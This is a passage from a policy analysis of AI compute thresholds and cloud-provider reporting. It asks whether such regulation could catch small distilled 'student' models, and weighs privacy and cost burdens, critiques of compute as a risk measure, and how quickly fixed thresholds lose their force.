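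A single run would barely show up in such totals. In a region where customers rent 100,000 H100s, the large student would account for 0.3% of six months' computing, the small one for 0.03%, and the fine-tuned one for about 0.00015%. The measure costs little and reveals nothing about individual customers, which is also why it can't find a student model.

### Sharing records between providers

Work that is spread over many sites or providers is harder to see. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) contains the best-developed response. Providers would report large jobs to a central body, using a code in place of the customer's name, so that the body could add up one customer's work across companies without learning who the customer is.

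Under the scheme, a job that might be training is first flagged at a threshold well below the legal one. Seferis and Fist suggest 10^24 FLOP for a legal threshold of 10^26. The central body then adds up the compute used by each customer's flagged jobs. It calls for an inspection if the total exceeds the legal threshold, or if the customer is computing fast enough to reach it within three or four years.

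The large student would trigger the first flag but not an inspection. At the same pace, its developer would perform only about 4 × 10^25 FLOP in three years. The small student uses a fifth of the compute needed to trigger the suggested flag. If a regulator kept the same hundredfold gap under the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the first flag would drop to 10^23 FLOP and cover the small student too.

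The scheme's assumptions would hold less well for runs that small. Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten providers can host a frontier run, and they accept extra false alarms because so few companies can afford one. Many more providers can rent out 256 chips, and thousands of customers may use that many. The method has not been tried on real providers' records, so the "likely feasible" in the paper's title is a judgment, and it concerns frontier training.

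In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) also want providers to share information, combined with customer checks and workload monitoring, but they think work on these measures is moving too slowly. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unregistered clusters or lowering the size at which owners must register. He says governments could also ask internet companies to look for suspicious traffic, or have intelligence agencies do it. These last two options would intrude much further on people who have nothing to do with AI.

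### Who would bear the costs

The loss of privacy depends mostly on what a provider or developer has to hand over. Chip-hours show roughly how much a customer computes, which competitors would like to know, but they contain no personal data. Training code and data are far more sensitive. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the data in an approved run could include medical or banking records and trade secrets. They would supervise and log every access and forbid inspectors from taking any data away. They still list leaks and government misuse of the monitoring as risks of their plan, though they believe an unrestrained race to superintelligence would concentrate power even more.

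In the United States, cloud providers could also challenge a reporting duty under the constitutional protection against forced speech. A duty to report objective figures such as chip-hours would probably be easier to defend in court than a duty to judge a customer's intentions.

Any fixed cost would hurt small companies most. If approval added $20,000 in legal and staff time to a run, that would be 0.5% of the large student's rent at the market average, 5% of the small student's, and ten times the fine-tuned student's. Delay could cost more than paperwork, since a company that has reserved 256 chips pays for them while it waits for approval.

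The lowest thresholds would affect academic research. A model with only 2 billion parameters reaches 10^22 FLOP if it is trained on 400 tokens per parameter, as recent open-weight models are. Scher and colleagues would allow exceptions for safety tests, self-driving cars and medical technology. But they would also restrict research on better training methods. They say such restrictions are normally a bad idea but consider them necessary here. A regulator that only wanted reports on mid-scale runs would not need these restrictions.

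### Whether training compute is the right measure

These costs would be easier to justify if training compute reliably indicated danger. Computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that it predicts risk poorly, because the relationship between compute and ability is uncertain and keeps changing. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) makes a similar case, citing training methods that achieve more with less compute.

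The same year, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds as a first filter. They argued that a FLOP total should identify the models that deserve a closer look, and that other evidence should decide what happens to them. A regulator can estimate the total before training starts, when there is no model to test. More computing has also generally produced more capable models, though the capability gained from a given amount keeps changing.

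Later work has mostly accepted both points. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) calls the criticisms reasonable but says thresholds are valuable as an easy, imperfect way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance. Ansari took much the same view in September 2026, describing thresholds as a useful pre-screen that does not address how people use a model after training. None of the laws he reviewed attaches a duty to inference.

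That omission matters more as developers let models compute for longer on each problem. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that the extra computing could make a model below a threshold as powerful as one above it. The paper suggests a second threshold of around 10^24 FLOP for models whose later training lets them benefit from the extra computing. This threshold would apply to the original training, so it could cover the fine-tuned student through its base model. It could also cover the large student, but the small one would still fall below it.

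The filter argument is convincing for frontier models but much weaker for student models. A regulator can review the models a filter selects and dismiss the harmless ones, but it would not review a dangerous model that the filter missed. A filter set at 10^26 FLOP would miss an efficient model such as Kimi K2.5. Lowering the threshold to 10^24 FLOP would include it, but would still exclude a small student model with one dangerous specialty.

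Some researchers would raise the threshold instead. In his April 2026 survey, Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP and review it regularly. Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either cope with many models or raise their thresholds over time. Higher thresholds would keep the workload manageable, but all three students would fall even further below them.

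### How quickly a fixed threshold goes out of date

Better training methods pull in the other direction. If the computing needed for a given ability falls by the same factor every year, the time until it has fallen by some larger factor is:

years = log(total reduction) ÷ log(yearly reduction)

A tenfold drop therefore takes 2.1 years if the requirement falls threefold a year, and 1.3 years if it falls sixfold. For a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today, the table shows how long it would be before a developer could reach the same ability with a tenth of the computing, or with the amount each of the two larger students uses.

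| Computing needed | Falls 3 times a year | Falls 6 times a year | Falls 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 7 months |
| 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP (large student) | 3.5 years | 2.2 years | 11 months |
| 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP (small student) | 5.7 years | 3.5 years | 1.5 years |

The first and last columns use the ends of the range that Barnett cites from researchers at Epoch AI and MIRI. A threshold set now might therefore last one year or five. Scher and colleagues, like Seferis and Fist, use the slow rate of threefold a year. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years of progress at the slow rate.

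A threshold could instead move with the frontier. Kumar and Manning tested a rule that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. In their middle forecast, it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, few enough for even a small agency to examine closely. With Grok 4 as the largest run, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP, 24 times the compute used to train the large student, and it would rise with each new largest run.

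The opposite policy is to keep monitoring the same level of ability, which means lowering the limits every year. At the slow rate, a 16-chip limit would have to fall to about five H100s after one year and two after two to give the same protection. Scher and colleagues note that if this continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually be powerful enough to matter. They doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.
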